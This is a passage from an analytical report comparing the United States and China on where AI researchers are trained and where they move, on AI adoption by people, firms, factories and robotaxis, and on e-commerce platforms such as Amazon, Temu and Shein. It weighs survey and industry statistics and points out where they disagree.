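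The finding that more than half of these authors never left China depends on the 85 without records. The share would be 65% if none of those 85 had ever left and 41% if all of them had. The true figure is more likely to be in the upper half of that range, because people without a public record tend to be young and have had less time to go abroad.

The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China. The Hoover study's finding that nearly half of the authors with known careers had been at a foreign institution is compatible with this, because the study counts every affiliation and The Economist counts only degrees. A student with three degrees from Peking University who spent a year visiting an American university would have a foreign affiliation but no foreign degree. Such short stays were common. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's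 Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart's first study, found that 24% of contributors had ties to the United States, and that 63% of those had spent just one year there.

The two claims also cover different people. The Economist looked at the core team behind one model, while the Hoover study looked at everyone named as an author on any of seven papers, including some who joined after R1.

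Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven DeepSeek papers have purely Chinese records, a smaller share than among all DeepSeek authors. This contradicts the stronger claim in Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, which cites DeepSeek as evidence that China's frontier AI comes from "talent that never left the country". Foreign experience may have helped people become central to the company. The pattern may also just reflect age, since people with longer careers have had more chances to go abroad.

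The study that followed 100 researchers already in the United States found that most had stayed. It is a fairer test of retention than the Hoover study, which argues that American institutions have a retention problem because 70.3% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Those authors had all worked on a Chinese company's papers, so most of them were bound to be in China however well American institutions retain researchers.

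DeepSeek is much better evidence that Chinese universities can train people for frontier work, because at least 145 of its authors learned to do that work without any recorded stay abroad.

### What moves researchers

The share of Chinese graduates working in China rose by about 24 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, and by 10 to 12 in the next three years. Most of this rise came before President Trump's second-term visa fees and research cuts, which are now blamed for it. Sheehan and Zhuang describe earlier causes: visa restrictions and delays from 2018, prosecutions of Chinese researchers that often collapsed, and the pandemic, which closed borders on both sides. In a 2021 survey of university researchers in the United States who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the government had racially profiled them.

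Good jobs in China also became much easier to find. According to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Ma called China's AI industry "formidable" and pointed to pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Stan reported that Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them. ByteDance, Ant Group and Kuaishou ran booths at NeurIPS in San Diego to recruit Chinese graduates of American universities. Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a leading researcher at OpenAI, its chief AI scientist.

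The Chinese government's Qiming Plan also offers returning scientists salaries above 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing, according to The Economist. Researchers who had recently gone home told the newspaper that jobs, interesting work and being near their families outweighed the long hours and fierce competition. Some still thought the United States had the stronger research environment. It also has far more computing power, which matters for large experiments.

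American policy has made it harder and more expensive for foreign researchers to come to the United States. The Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on new visas for foreign talent, which Ostrovsky reported might hurt American innovation. It has since proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, the main work permit for skilled foreigners. A frontier laboratory can afford that for someone it badly wants, but a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher would pay more for the visa than for a year of the researcher's salary.

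A 2020 presidential order still bars some Chinese students from graduate study in the United States, and Ma wants the government to repeal it. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. These measures affect future researchers more than established ones, so the damage to the American workforce would take years to appear in conference data. MacroPolo calculated in 2020 that if every researcher with an undergraduate degree from China had to leave, the United States would lose 29% of its top AI researchers and the number in China would more than double.

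China has had little success in recruiting people who are not Chinese. In October 2025 it introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers come without a sponsoring employer. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) also describes lucrative research grants for foreigners. The visa is too new to judge from the 2025 conference, whose papers were submitted before it existed. It also doesn't affect returning Chinese citizens, the group China has been most successful in attracting, because they don't need a visa.

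Beijing now also restricts departures. Rules that took effect on 15 September 2026 allow exit bans on people the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026). Some AI experts at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, already needed approval to travel abroad. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had extended this requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026).

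Travel limits may keep some researchers in China while discouraging others from returning. If Lin took a senior job at Moonshot, she might need permission to attend the next conference in San Diego, and her family might need it to visit friends in California. An ambitious graduate in Beijing has a new reason to leave before becoming important enough for the rules to apply. The limits also make the retention figures harder to interpret, because a rise after 2026 could mean that more researchers want to stay in China or that fewer are allowed to leave.

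## Deployment: AI in use among people, businesses, factories and vehicles

China has more AI users than the United States and installs nine times as many industrial robots. But it has four times the population and roughly eight times as many factory workers, so the two countries are much closer after adjusting for size.

Deployment has three parts that can change independently. Reach is the share of people or firms that use AI at all, intensity is how much they use it, and depth is whether they have reorganised work around it. An insurance company whose staff all use a chatbot only to polish their emails has full reach, low intensity and no depth.

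### How many people use AI

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the government body that counts internet users, put the number of generative AI users in China at 515 million in June 2025, according to Newsgd's *China's generative AI users double to 515 mln*. The number reached 602 million that December, according to Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026). It passed 700 million, just over half the population, in the first half of 2026, according to an estimate reported in 王's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (2026).

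Microsoft, which measures both countries by the same method, instead ranks the United States ahead of China. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that 26.3% of working-age Americans used AI in a 2025 round, compared with 15.4% of working-age Chinese people. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that the American share rose to 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, which was still only 21st in the world.

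Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) defines a user as someone aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period. Microsoft starts with anonymised data on its own software, including data from more than a billion Windows devices, then adjusts for other devices, internet access and population.

Its Chinese figure is almost certainly too low. China has about 970 million people aged 15 to 64, so 15.4% comes to about 150 million users, but the data firm QuestMobile counted 172 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao alone in September 2025. Windows data cannot directly measure phone use, and an adjustment that works for American office workers may work badly for a country where so much internet use is through mobile apps.

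The American figure looks low too. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found in an August 2025 survey that 54.6% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, about twice Microsoft's estimate. CNNIC's share for June 2025 was 36.5%, but of China's whole population, including infants and the very old. If all 515 million users had been of working age, they would have made up 53% of that age group.

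| Period | Who counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Microsoft | Ages 15 to 64 | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Mid-2025, national surveys | Ages 18 to 64 in the US, everyone in China | 54.6% | 36.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026, Microsoft | Ages 15 to 64 | 33.0% | – |
| First half of 2026, CNNIC | Everyone | – | over 50% |

The United States was therefore probably ahead in mid-2025, though by less than either comparison implies. China may well have drawn level since then, as its count has grown by more than a third, while Microsoft's estimate of the American share grew by about a quarter over a similar period.

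User numbers for single assistants are not enough to show whether the United States or China leads in AI use. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, but that count is worldwide, excluding places such as China where OpenAI does not offer it. Doubao's users are nearly all Chinese.

### Businesses, and the wording of a question

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the last two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% between 21 September and 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Large firms are more likely to use AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six most recent surveys and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 27.9% of those with 50 to 99 and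 23.3% of those with fewer than five.

China's nearest equivalent figure covers manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, about $3 million. More than 30% of them had adopted AI by June 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). The figure leaves out the smallest factories and all service companies, which the American survey includes. It might also count a firm that tried AI once and stopped, whereas the American survey counts only firms that used AI in the last two weeks.

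Small changes in the wording of a survey can alter the measured rate of AI use by more than any plausible gap between the countries. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. The rate rose to about 18% when it began asking about AI in any business function, as Tabarrok (2026) recounts in *AI and Employment*. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms use AI.

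Since 19 October 2026, following an executive order, the bureau has asked businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The new wording may cause another break in the series.

At most, these figures show that sizable Chinese manufacturers and American firms with 50 to 250 employees report using AI at similar rates.

### How much they use it

Chinese officials publish the number of tokens that AI models process across the country each day, a measure of how intensively AI is used. The United States has no official equivalent. A token is roughly three-quarters of an English word. The daily total passed 140 trillion in March 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*) and exceeded 500 trillion by June (TechNode, 2026, *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows*).

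Those numbers are hard to reconcile with the forecast in CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026). At 500 trillion a day, the second half of the year alone would use 92 quadrillion tokens, leaving only 8 quadrillion for the first half. That is an average of 44 trillion a day, but daily use had already passed 140 trillion in March. Either the forecast was out of date when it appeared or the two counts include different things.

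Token counts are also a poor measure of how much people use AI. Spread over 700 million users, 500 trillion tokens a day is more than 700,000 each, or about half a million English words. That is close to the length of *War and Peace*, and more than anyone reads or writes in a day. Much of the volume probably comes from agents, which reread their instructions, documents and earlier results at each step of a task, so a wasteful agent adds more to the national total than an efficient one.

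Google said in October 2025 that its products processed 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. That is nearly a third of what all of China used per day five months later. The comparison is rough because Google's figure includes use outside the United States, but it also covers only one American company, so China's total is not evidence that it uses AI more intensively than the United States.

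Time spent is a better measure of people's AI use. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of executives regularly use AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. CNNIC reports that 76% of Chinese users ask AI questions and 36% use it for work summaries, minutes or presentations, but it doesn't report how long they spend using it.

### Whether work has changed

In a Census supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of American firms said AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it. Headcount is an imperfect measure of how deeply firms use AI, because a company can reorganise completely and keep the same staff. But Yotzov and colleagues also asked executives about productivity, and about nine in ten reported no effect over the past three years. The executives expected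 a gain of 1.4% over the next three.

China grades its smart factories at four levels. Officials say the country has built more than 56,000 "basic" factories, 9,000 "advanced", 500 "excellent" and 15 "leading", according to Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). With over 100 basic factories for every excellent one, deep change is rare by the government's own standard.

China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026) reports that one energy company used AI camera inspection to cut the defect rate on a battery line from 0.3% to 0.05%, a reduction of 2,500 faulty items per million. The AI may only replace an inspector by catching faulty batteries, or it may change how the line runs by helping engineers trace each fault to its cause. Official reports choose their success stories, so this case is weak evidence about the typical factory.

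### AI Plus: targets and local government

China's State Council launched the AI Plus initiative in August 2025. It covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan calls for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. It also aims for China to become an "intelligent" economy and society by 2035.

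The plan does not specify whose use counts towards the 70%. If the share of generative AI users reported by CNNIC is a fair guide, China is roughly on course. That share rose by about six points in the second half of 2025 and by at least seven in the first half of 2026. If it rose by another seven points every six months, it would reach about 71% at the end of 2027. But smart devices count too, so a phone with a preinstalled assistant could help meet the target even if its owner rarely opens it.

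Chinese local governments do much of the practical work of deploying AI, mainly by making it cheaper. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered cloud companies up to 50% off their electricity bills for AI. In 2025 Shanghai announced 1 billion yuan of vouchers to help companies pay for computing power, models and training data. Other local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce data for training the robots, according to Chan's testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

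These subsidies are better at spreading AI widely than at getting firms to use it deeply. A voucher can lead a small manufacturer to try a model, but it does not supply an engineer who knows both the model and the factory. Officials who must report progress also have reason to favour what they can count, such as users and certified factories.

### Industrial robots

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, up from 54% in 2024. The United States installed almost 38,500 and overtook Japan as the second-largest market, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

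The ninefold difference mostly reflects the size of Chinese manufacturing. The United States has about 12.7 million manufacturing workers, and China has at least 100 million:

- China: 354,000 ÷ 100 million ≈ 35 new robots per 10,000 workers
- United States: 38,500 ÷ 12.7 million ≈ 30 new robots per 10,000 workers

Some estimates put China's manufacturing workforce at 120 million, which would lower its rate to about 30, level with the United States. But China's rate is growing faster. Installations rose 20% in China in 2025, compared with 12% in the United States.

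Chinese suppliers sold 195,000 of the robots installed in China. Their market share fell from 57% to 55% because foreign suppliers' installations grew by 27% while theirs grew by 15%, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

These counts measure automation, of which AI is only a part. A robot arm that welds the same seam all day can follow a fixed program without AI. Robot numbers matter to the AI comparison mainly because a factory that already has robots, sensors and people to maintain them can add AI more easily than one that relies on hand tools.

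### Humanoid robots

China's lead in humanoid robots is much larger, but the market is small. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. The Chinese companies AgiBot and Unitree shipped more than 5,100 and about 4,200 of them, while the American companies Tesla and Figure AI shipped around 150 each. Unitree says it made more than 5,000 that year.

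CNNIC expects Chinese output of humanoid robots to exceed 100,000 in 2026, nearly eight times global shipments in 2025. Sales on that scale would not necessarily mean the robots were doing useful work. Chan says the carmakers Xiaomi and NIO are still experimenting with them on assembly lines, and some robots go to laboratories that collect training data. For now, shipments mostly show that China can build humanoids cheaply and in quantity. Chan rates American companies such as Physical Intelligence and Google DeepMind among the best at the models that control robots, but thinks they may struggle to match China's production.

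### Robotaxis

Self-driving taxis are harder to deploy because passengers have to trust them with their lives and regulators have to allow them on the road. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gives more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest Chinese robotaxi service. Baidu said it gave more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo had reported that level in April, so Apollo Go was then about six months behind. Apollo Go was in 22 cities, including some abroad where it was still testing, while Waymo carried paying passengers in five metropolitan areas and gave far more rides in each.

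Two smaller Chinese companies have also expanded. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and planned to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide had about 750, and in October 2025 it won permission to run a driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi. Fleet size is only a rough guide to the number of rides, since a car in a busy district may carry several times as many passengers as one in a suburb.

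Waymo's safety record is better documented than Apollo Go's. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. American operators must also report crashes to a federal regulator, which publishes the reports. China has no comparable public record, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for Apollo Go.

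Injury rates also miss some failures. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, so the incident would not affect its injury rate. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide but continued on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, but the passenger was unhurt.

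On this evidence, the United States leads in robotaxis in both number of rides and evidence of safety, though Baidu's figures are a year older than Waymo's. The Chinese companies have expanded abroad faster.

### Chinese open models abroad

Chinese companies have exported AI mostly by releasing models for free. According to China's industry ministry, people around the world have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Luong found that developers on the site had built more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen by March 2026.

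Ten billion downloads may represent fewer than a billion users, because automated systems often download a model again each time they start a new server. One busy company can therefore account for thousands of downloads. Modified versions of a model are better evidence of interest because making one takes work, although many attract no users.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to models from many companies through one account, shows which models they use. In the week to 26 July 2026, Chinese models processed more tokens there than American ones for the 13th week in a row, according to Xinhua. The six most used models in July were all Chinese.

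OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, however, and large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud provider. Some of its users may be in China, and it offers some models free. A share of tokens also overstates a cheap model's share of spending. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though Artificial Analysis gave them the same score. If Chinese models had 60% of the tokens and those prices were typical, they would receive this share of the money:

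(0.6 × 1.20) / (0.6 × 1.20 + 0.4 × 4.81) ≈ 27%

Price is the main reason companies give for choosing Chinese models. Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb, said its customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen because it is fast, good and cheap. A company can also adapt an open model to its own work and run it on its own servers. This keeps customers' data in-house, and no supplier can withdraw the model or raise its price.

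Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* found that DeepSeek was widely used in Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, where leading American companies do not offer their services, and in parts of Africa, where a free model appeals to people who cannot afford a subscription.

Luong argues that when models are widely used abroad, developers improve them, which attracts more users and leads to further improvements. One weakness in this loop is that a company running Qwen on its own servers pays Alibaba nothing and sends it no data. Alibaba benefits from such use only if outsiders publish their improvements, build tools that work best with Qwen or later buy Alibaba's cloud services.

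### Does wider use make a country more powerful?

Many people who think China is ahead in AI, despite its weaker models, rely on an argument about diffusion:

1. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or AI, changes the balance of economic power mainly through how widely a country adopts it, and less through who invents it.
2. China is adopting AI faster than the United States.
3. China will therefore gain more economic power from AI.

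Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the best-known case for the importance of adoption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the United States overtook Britain before the First World War because it spread machine-based manufacturing through its whole economy, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. Germany, which had the best chemists, did not gain as much.

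Ding's *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023) argues that China is weaker at spreading new technology through its economy than at inventing it. Ding split the indicators in a global innovation index into measures of invention and measures of diffusion. China ranked about 14th on average for invention but only about 47th for diffusion. Chinese businesses had also been slower than American ones to adopt cloud computing and industrial software. Ding counted 159 universities in the United States that could train AI engineers to a reasonable standard, compared with 29 in China. China would therefore look stronger than it was if judged only by its best laboratories and largest companies.

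The natural objection to Ding's argument is that most of its evidence dates from around 2020, and Chinese factories have since begun to install more robots than the rest of the world combined. Luong adds that Chinese factories also produce training data, an advantage that American laboratories cannot easily match with text from the internet.

The reply covers only part of Ding's case. Ding's theory is about a technology spreading across the whole economy, including small firms in unglamorous industries. Electronics, vehicles, and metal products and machinery took 254,000 of the 354,000 robots that China installed in 2025, or 72%, and a boom in these three large sectors is compatible with slow diffusion everywhere else. The 700 million people who use generative AI are better evidence of wide adoption, though most of them mainly ask it questions.

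Even if China adopts AI faster, it will gain more overall only if each Chinese adopter benefits about as much as an American one. If AI made half of Chinese workers 1% more productive and a third of American workers 2% more productive, average productivity would rise by 0.5% in China and about 0.7% in the United States. The surveys of American firms suggest that most have gained almost nothing so far, so either country still has plenty of time to pull ahead.

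History also suggests that integrating a technology deeply into work takes longer than spreading it widely. The economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) how American factories first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. Productivity rose decades later, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

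Adopting AI in factories matters more to China's economy than to America's. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's, so a 1% productivity gain in factories adds about 0.25% to China's output and 0.1% to America's. The United States would need to find most of its gains in offices, hospitals, shops and software companies, where robots matter less and model quality may matter more.

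## E-commerce

China sells more physical goods online than any other country, about $1.8 trillion worth in 2025, or one and a half times the American total. But Americans spend almost three times as much online per person, and Amazon takes in more revenue than Alibaba, JD.com and PDD (the owner of Pinduoduo and Temu) combined. Shopping platforms matter to AI because they use it to choose what each customer sees, and because their profits help pay for AI research and data centres.

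### Sales, orders and revenue

Online retail sales are a national statistic that measures the value of what consumers order over the internet. Gross merchandise value (GMV) is a company's own total for the value of orders placed through its platform, whoever owns the goods. Revenue is the part the company books as its own. The table shows how a platform records the sale of a $20 dress if outside merchants pay a 15% fee.

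| What happens to the dress | GMV | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The platform buys it and resells it | $20 | $20 |
| An outside merchant sells it through the platform | $20 | $3 |
| The outside merchant's customer returns it and the platform refunds the fee | often still $20 | $0 |

The fashion company Shein sells its own goods and also hosts other merchants. 周 (2026), in *418亿美元背后，SHEIN的增长公式得变了*, explains that Shein books the full price of its own goods but only fees on other merchants' sales. Partly for this reason, its orders grew by about 4.6% in the first quarter of 2026 while its revenue grew by only 1.1%.

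### The two national totals

The Chinese figures below come from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Total Retail Sales of Consumer Goods in December 2025*. The American figures are sums of the four quarters in the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). Dollar amounts use the average 2025 rate of 7.14 yuan to the dollar, derived from the State Council of China's figures for GDP per person.

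| 2025 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Online retail sales | $1.83 trillion (13.1 trillion yuan) | $1.23 trillion |
| All retail sales | $7.02 trillion (50.1 trillion yuan) | $7.52 trillion |
| Online share | 26.1% | 16.4% |
| Online sales per person | about $1,300 | about $3,600 |

China also publishes a larger total, 16 trillion yuan ($2.24 trillion), which includes services and virtual goods. The American count leaves out online travel and ticket agencies, so China's figure for physical goods is the closer match. But China counts self-employed sellers, while the Census Bureau has excluded businesses without paid employees since April 2025.

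The two retail totals also differ, because China's includes restaurants and the American one does not. Both include cars and fuel, which few people buy online. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) excluded all three categories and found that the American online share was 25% in the last quarter of 2025, which includes the holiday season. The same method gives roughly 22% for the whole year. Excluding these categories from the Chinese total gives about 35%. With or without them, the Chinese share is about 1.6 times the American one.

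Online sales are now growing faster in the United States than in China. American online sales reached $347.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 10.4% from a year earlier, and made up 17.9% of retail sales, according to the Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales* (2026). China's online goods sales rose 4.8% in the first half of the year, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Total Retail Sales of Consumer Goods in the First Half of 2026*, but only 2.9% over the first ten months, according to Xinhua's *China's retail sales of goods, services up 2.5 pct* (2026). These two rates imply almost no year-on-year growth from July to October.

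Neither country adjusts these figures for inflation, so part of the American growth may be higher prices. The size of China's lead also depends on the exchange rate. At the late-2026 rate of about 6.7 yuan to the dollar, China's 2025 sales would be worth $1.95 trillion, and its lead over the United States would be 58% instead of 49%.

### Why China sells so much online

Delivery in China is very cheap. Courier companies handled about 199 billion parcels in 2025, roughly 140 per person, and received about 7.5 yuan ($1) for each. A courier who serves a few apartment towers can drop off dozens of parcels at one stop, while an American driver may cover a suburb one house at a time. China's online goods sales average only about $9 per parcel, so many of them would not be worthwhile at an American delivery price of several dollars.

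Payment is also easy, because most shoppers already have Alipay or WeChat Pay on their phones. Many sellers are close to the factories that supply them, so they can order a small batch, see whether it sells and reorder within days. This reduces the risk of being left with unsold clothes.

Chinese platforms also found cheap ways to attract customers. Pinduoduo offered a lower price to people who persuaded friends to join an order, so shoppers advertised for free and merchants sold in larger batches. On Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, hosts demonstrate goods in live videos and answer questions while viewers buy. The format helps sell things people were not looking for, although buyers often return impulse purchases.

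More recently, growth has come from local delivery within about an hour. China's commerce ministry credits it as one of the drivers, according to ChinaTechNews' *Online Retail Sales Rise 3.7% in First 10 Months of 2026* (2026). Alibaba, JD.com and the food-delivery company Meituan spent heavily on subsidies in 2025 to win these orders from one another.

### How Amazon makes its money

Amazon's strength comes from combining several businesses. Outside merchants pay it to store and deliver their goods. Keeping stock close to customers makes delivery fast, which persuades people to pay for Prime membership. Members then have a reason to shop at Amazon first, and merchants pay to advertise to them. Advertising brought in more than $68 billion in 2025.

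Amazon's cloud business produced 18% of its revenue that year but 57% of its $80 billion operating profit. That profit gives Amazon far more money to invest in warehouses, chips and AI than retail alone would. High American spending also helps, because a $5 delivery cost is easier to cover on a $60 order than on a $9 one.

### Who is the largest?

| 2025 | Revenue | Net profit |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $717 billion | $78 billion |
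| JD.com | about $183 billion | about $3 billion |
| Alibaba | about $142 billion | about $13 billion |
| PDD | about $60 billion | about $14 billion |

The three Chinese companies' ranking by profit is the reverse of their ranking by revenue. JD.com buys and resells most of its goods, so it records the full sale price as revenue but keeps little of it as profit. PDD mostly sells advertising and services to merchants, so its revenue is small compared with the value of the goods sold on its platforms.

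A third ranking, by gross merchandise value (GMV), relies on old figures because the Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. Alibaba's last reported GMV was 8.3 trillion yuan ($1.2 trillion at the 2025 exchange rate), for the year to March 2022. JD.com reported 3.3 trillion yuan for 2021, and PDD reported 2.4 trillion. Chinese press reports put Douyin's GMV at about 3.5 trillion yuan in 2024, but its owner, ByteDance, is private and does not publish Douyin's revenue or profit.

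Amazon does not publish GMV either, but its accounts allow a rough estimate. Its own online stores sold about $270 billion of goods in 2025, and outside merchants supplied about 61% of the items sold on its sites. If the merchants' items had the same average price as Amazon's own, the total was about $690 billion (270 ÷ 0.39). Alibaba's last published figure is well above that, even though Amazon has five times Alibaba's revenue.

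Euromonitor reports that as many as half of the third-party sellers on Amazon's American marketplace were based in China by 2024. Amazon's scale therefore partly reflects the success of Chinese exporters, although Amazon keeps the customers and collects the fees.

JD.com's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 309.6 billion yuan, according to a headline carried with 第一财经's *拼多多：第三季度营收1083亿元，净利润295亿元* (2026). PDD's revenue rose by only 0.1% from a year earlier, to 108.3 billion yuan, its slowest growth since it went public, according to 财新网's *拼多多收入滞涨但利润超预期 股价拉升涨超11%* (2026). Its advertising revenue rose by 12% while its transaction fees fell by 12%, according to 凤凰网's *股价突然飙涨10%，千亿电商巨头营收几乎零增长* (2026). Its operating profit still rose by 25%, largely because it spent 5 billion yuan less on sales and marketing. PDD does not report Temu's results separately, so its accounts do not show how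 much of the fall in fees came from abroad.

### Temu, Shein and TikTok Shop

In Temu's original model, Chinese factories and merchants send goods to a Temu warehouse in China, and Temu sets the price, finds customers abroad and arranges shipping. Temu later added merchants who keep stock in the customer's country. Shein mostly sells clothes under its own brands, ordering small batches from Chinese suppliers and reordering what sells. TikTok Shop sells products through videos and live streams, and creators earn a commission on what their viewers buy.

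Whether Shein counts as a Chinese company depends on the criterion used. Its head office is in Singapore, but it was founded in China, most of its suppliers are there, and it obtained approval from China's securities regulator before listing in Hong Kong in September 2026.

Temu and Shein relied on a customs rule known as de minimis. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de minimis*, describes it as a value threshold below which a country waives duty, because collecting a few dollars on a parcel can cost more than it raises. The American threshold was $800, far above the price of a typical order. A retailer that imported a container of dresses paid duty on it, while Shein could fly the same dresses to customers one parcel at a time and pay no duty.

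### After the American exemption ended

The United States ended the duty exemption for low-value parcels from China and Hong Kong on 2 May 2025 and from the rest of the world on 29 August. Temu and Shein raised prices, and Temu cut its American advertising. The March figures below are calculated from the change in users reported in NewsNation's *US shoppers ditching Shein, Temu as trade loophole closes*. The revenue figures come from 周.

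| United States | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Temu's monthly users | 82 million (March 2025) | 40 million (June 2025) |
| Shein's monthly users | 47 million (March 2025) | 41 million (June 2025) |
| Shein's first-quarter revenue | $2.38 billion (2025) | $2.04 billion (2026) |

Sales data for the first months are less consistent. Fortune (2025) reported that weekly sales in June were down by as much as 33% at Temu and 23% at Shein. But according to EMARKETER's *Temu’s sales slump continues as ad spend dwindles*, Shein's weekly sales returned to growth that month. Both can be true if 23% was the drop in Shein's worst week. By September, Shein's US sales were about 8% lower than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Shein’s Robust US Growth Evaporates After Trump Tariff Hit* (2025).

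Temu's audience seems to have recovered. Digiday's *Tariffs forced Temu to slash its U.S. ad spend* reported that Temu's monthly American users rose by 21% year on year between January and May 2026. Most of the comparison period fell before the exemption ended, so Temu may now have more American users than it did then. It is unknown whether they spend as much.

Shein's orders in the United States have also recovered better than its revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it delivered a mid-single-digit percentage more orders there than a year earlier, but its revenue from them fell by 9.4%. Shein attributes the fall to a larger share of marketplace orders, on which it books only fees. This is consistent with its accounting but hard to check. Its service revenue, which includes those fees, fell by 19% worldwide over the same period, though Europe could account for that.

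### Europe closes the same route

As Temu pulled back in the United States, its sales grew in Europe. In May 2025 they were up 63% from a year earlier in the European Union and 38% in Britain, according to EMARKETER. The EU ended its own duty exemption for parcels worth up to €150 on 1 July 2026. Until July 2028, importers are due to pay a temporary flat duty of €3 for each category of product in a small parcel.

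A flat duty falls most heavily on cheap goods. A €20 parcel with a top, a phone case and a toy carries €9 of duty, or 45%, while a single €140 coat carries about 2%. A €2 handling fee has also applied since 1 November. mobiFlip's *Temu verliert massiv* (2026) describes it as a charge per parcel, but SHEIN's *截至2026年9月30日止三个月的业绩公告* (2026) describes it as one per product category, which would add much more to the price of mixed orders.

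The effect on Shein was larger in Europe than in the United States. 第一财经 reported Shein's third-quarter revenue by region, and the 2025 amounts below are calculated from the percentage changes.

| Shein's third-quarter revenue | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | $4.11 billion | $2.98 billion | −27.6% |
| United States | $2.61 billion | $2.37 billion | −9.4% |
| Rest of the world | $4.18 billion | $4.93 billion | +17.7% |
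| Total | $10.91 billion | $10.27 billion | −5.9% |

Shein also cut its advertising in Europe, so the duty does not explain the whole fall in sales there. Across all regions, it spent $747 million less on marketing than a year earlier, so its operating profit rose while its sales fell. mobiFlip reports that Temu and AliExpress also came under pressure in Europe, while Amazon, Zalando and Vinted gained. Those data predate the handling fee.

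Shein's answer is to stop sending single parcels. 王 (2026), in *全球贸易政策波动之下，三季度收入同比下降5.9%*, explains how the new system works:

1. Shein forecasts demand for the next few days.
2. It packs different styles together in China and ships them to Europe in bulk.
3. A warehouse in Europe sorts the goods and sends each customer's order.

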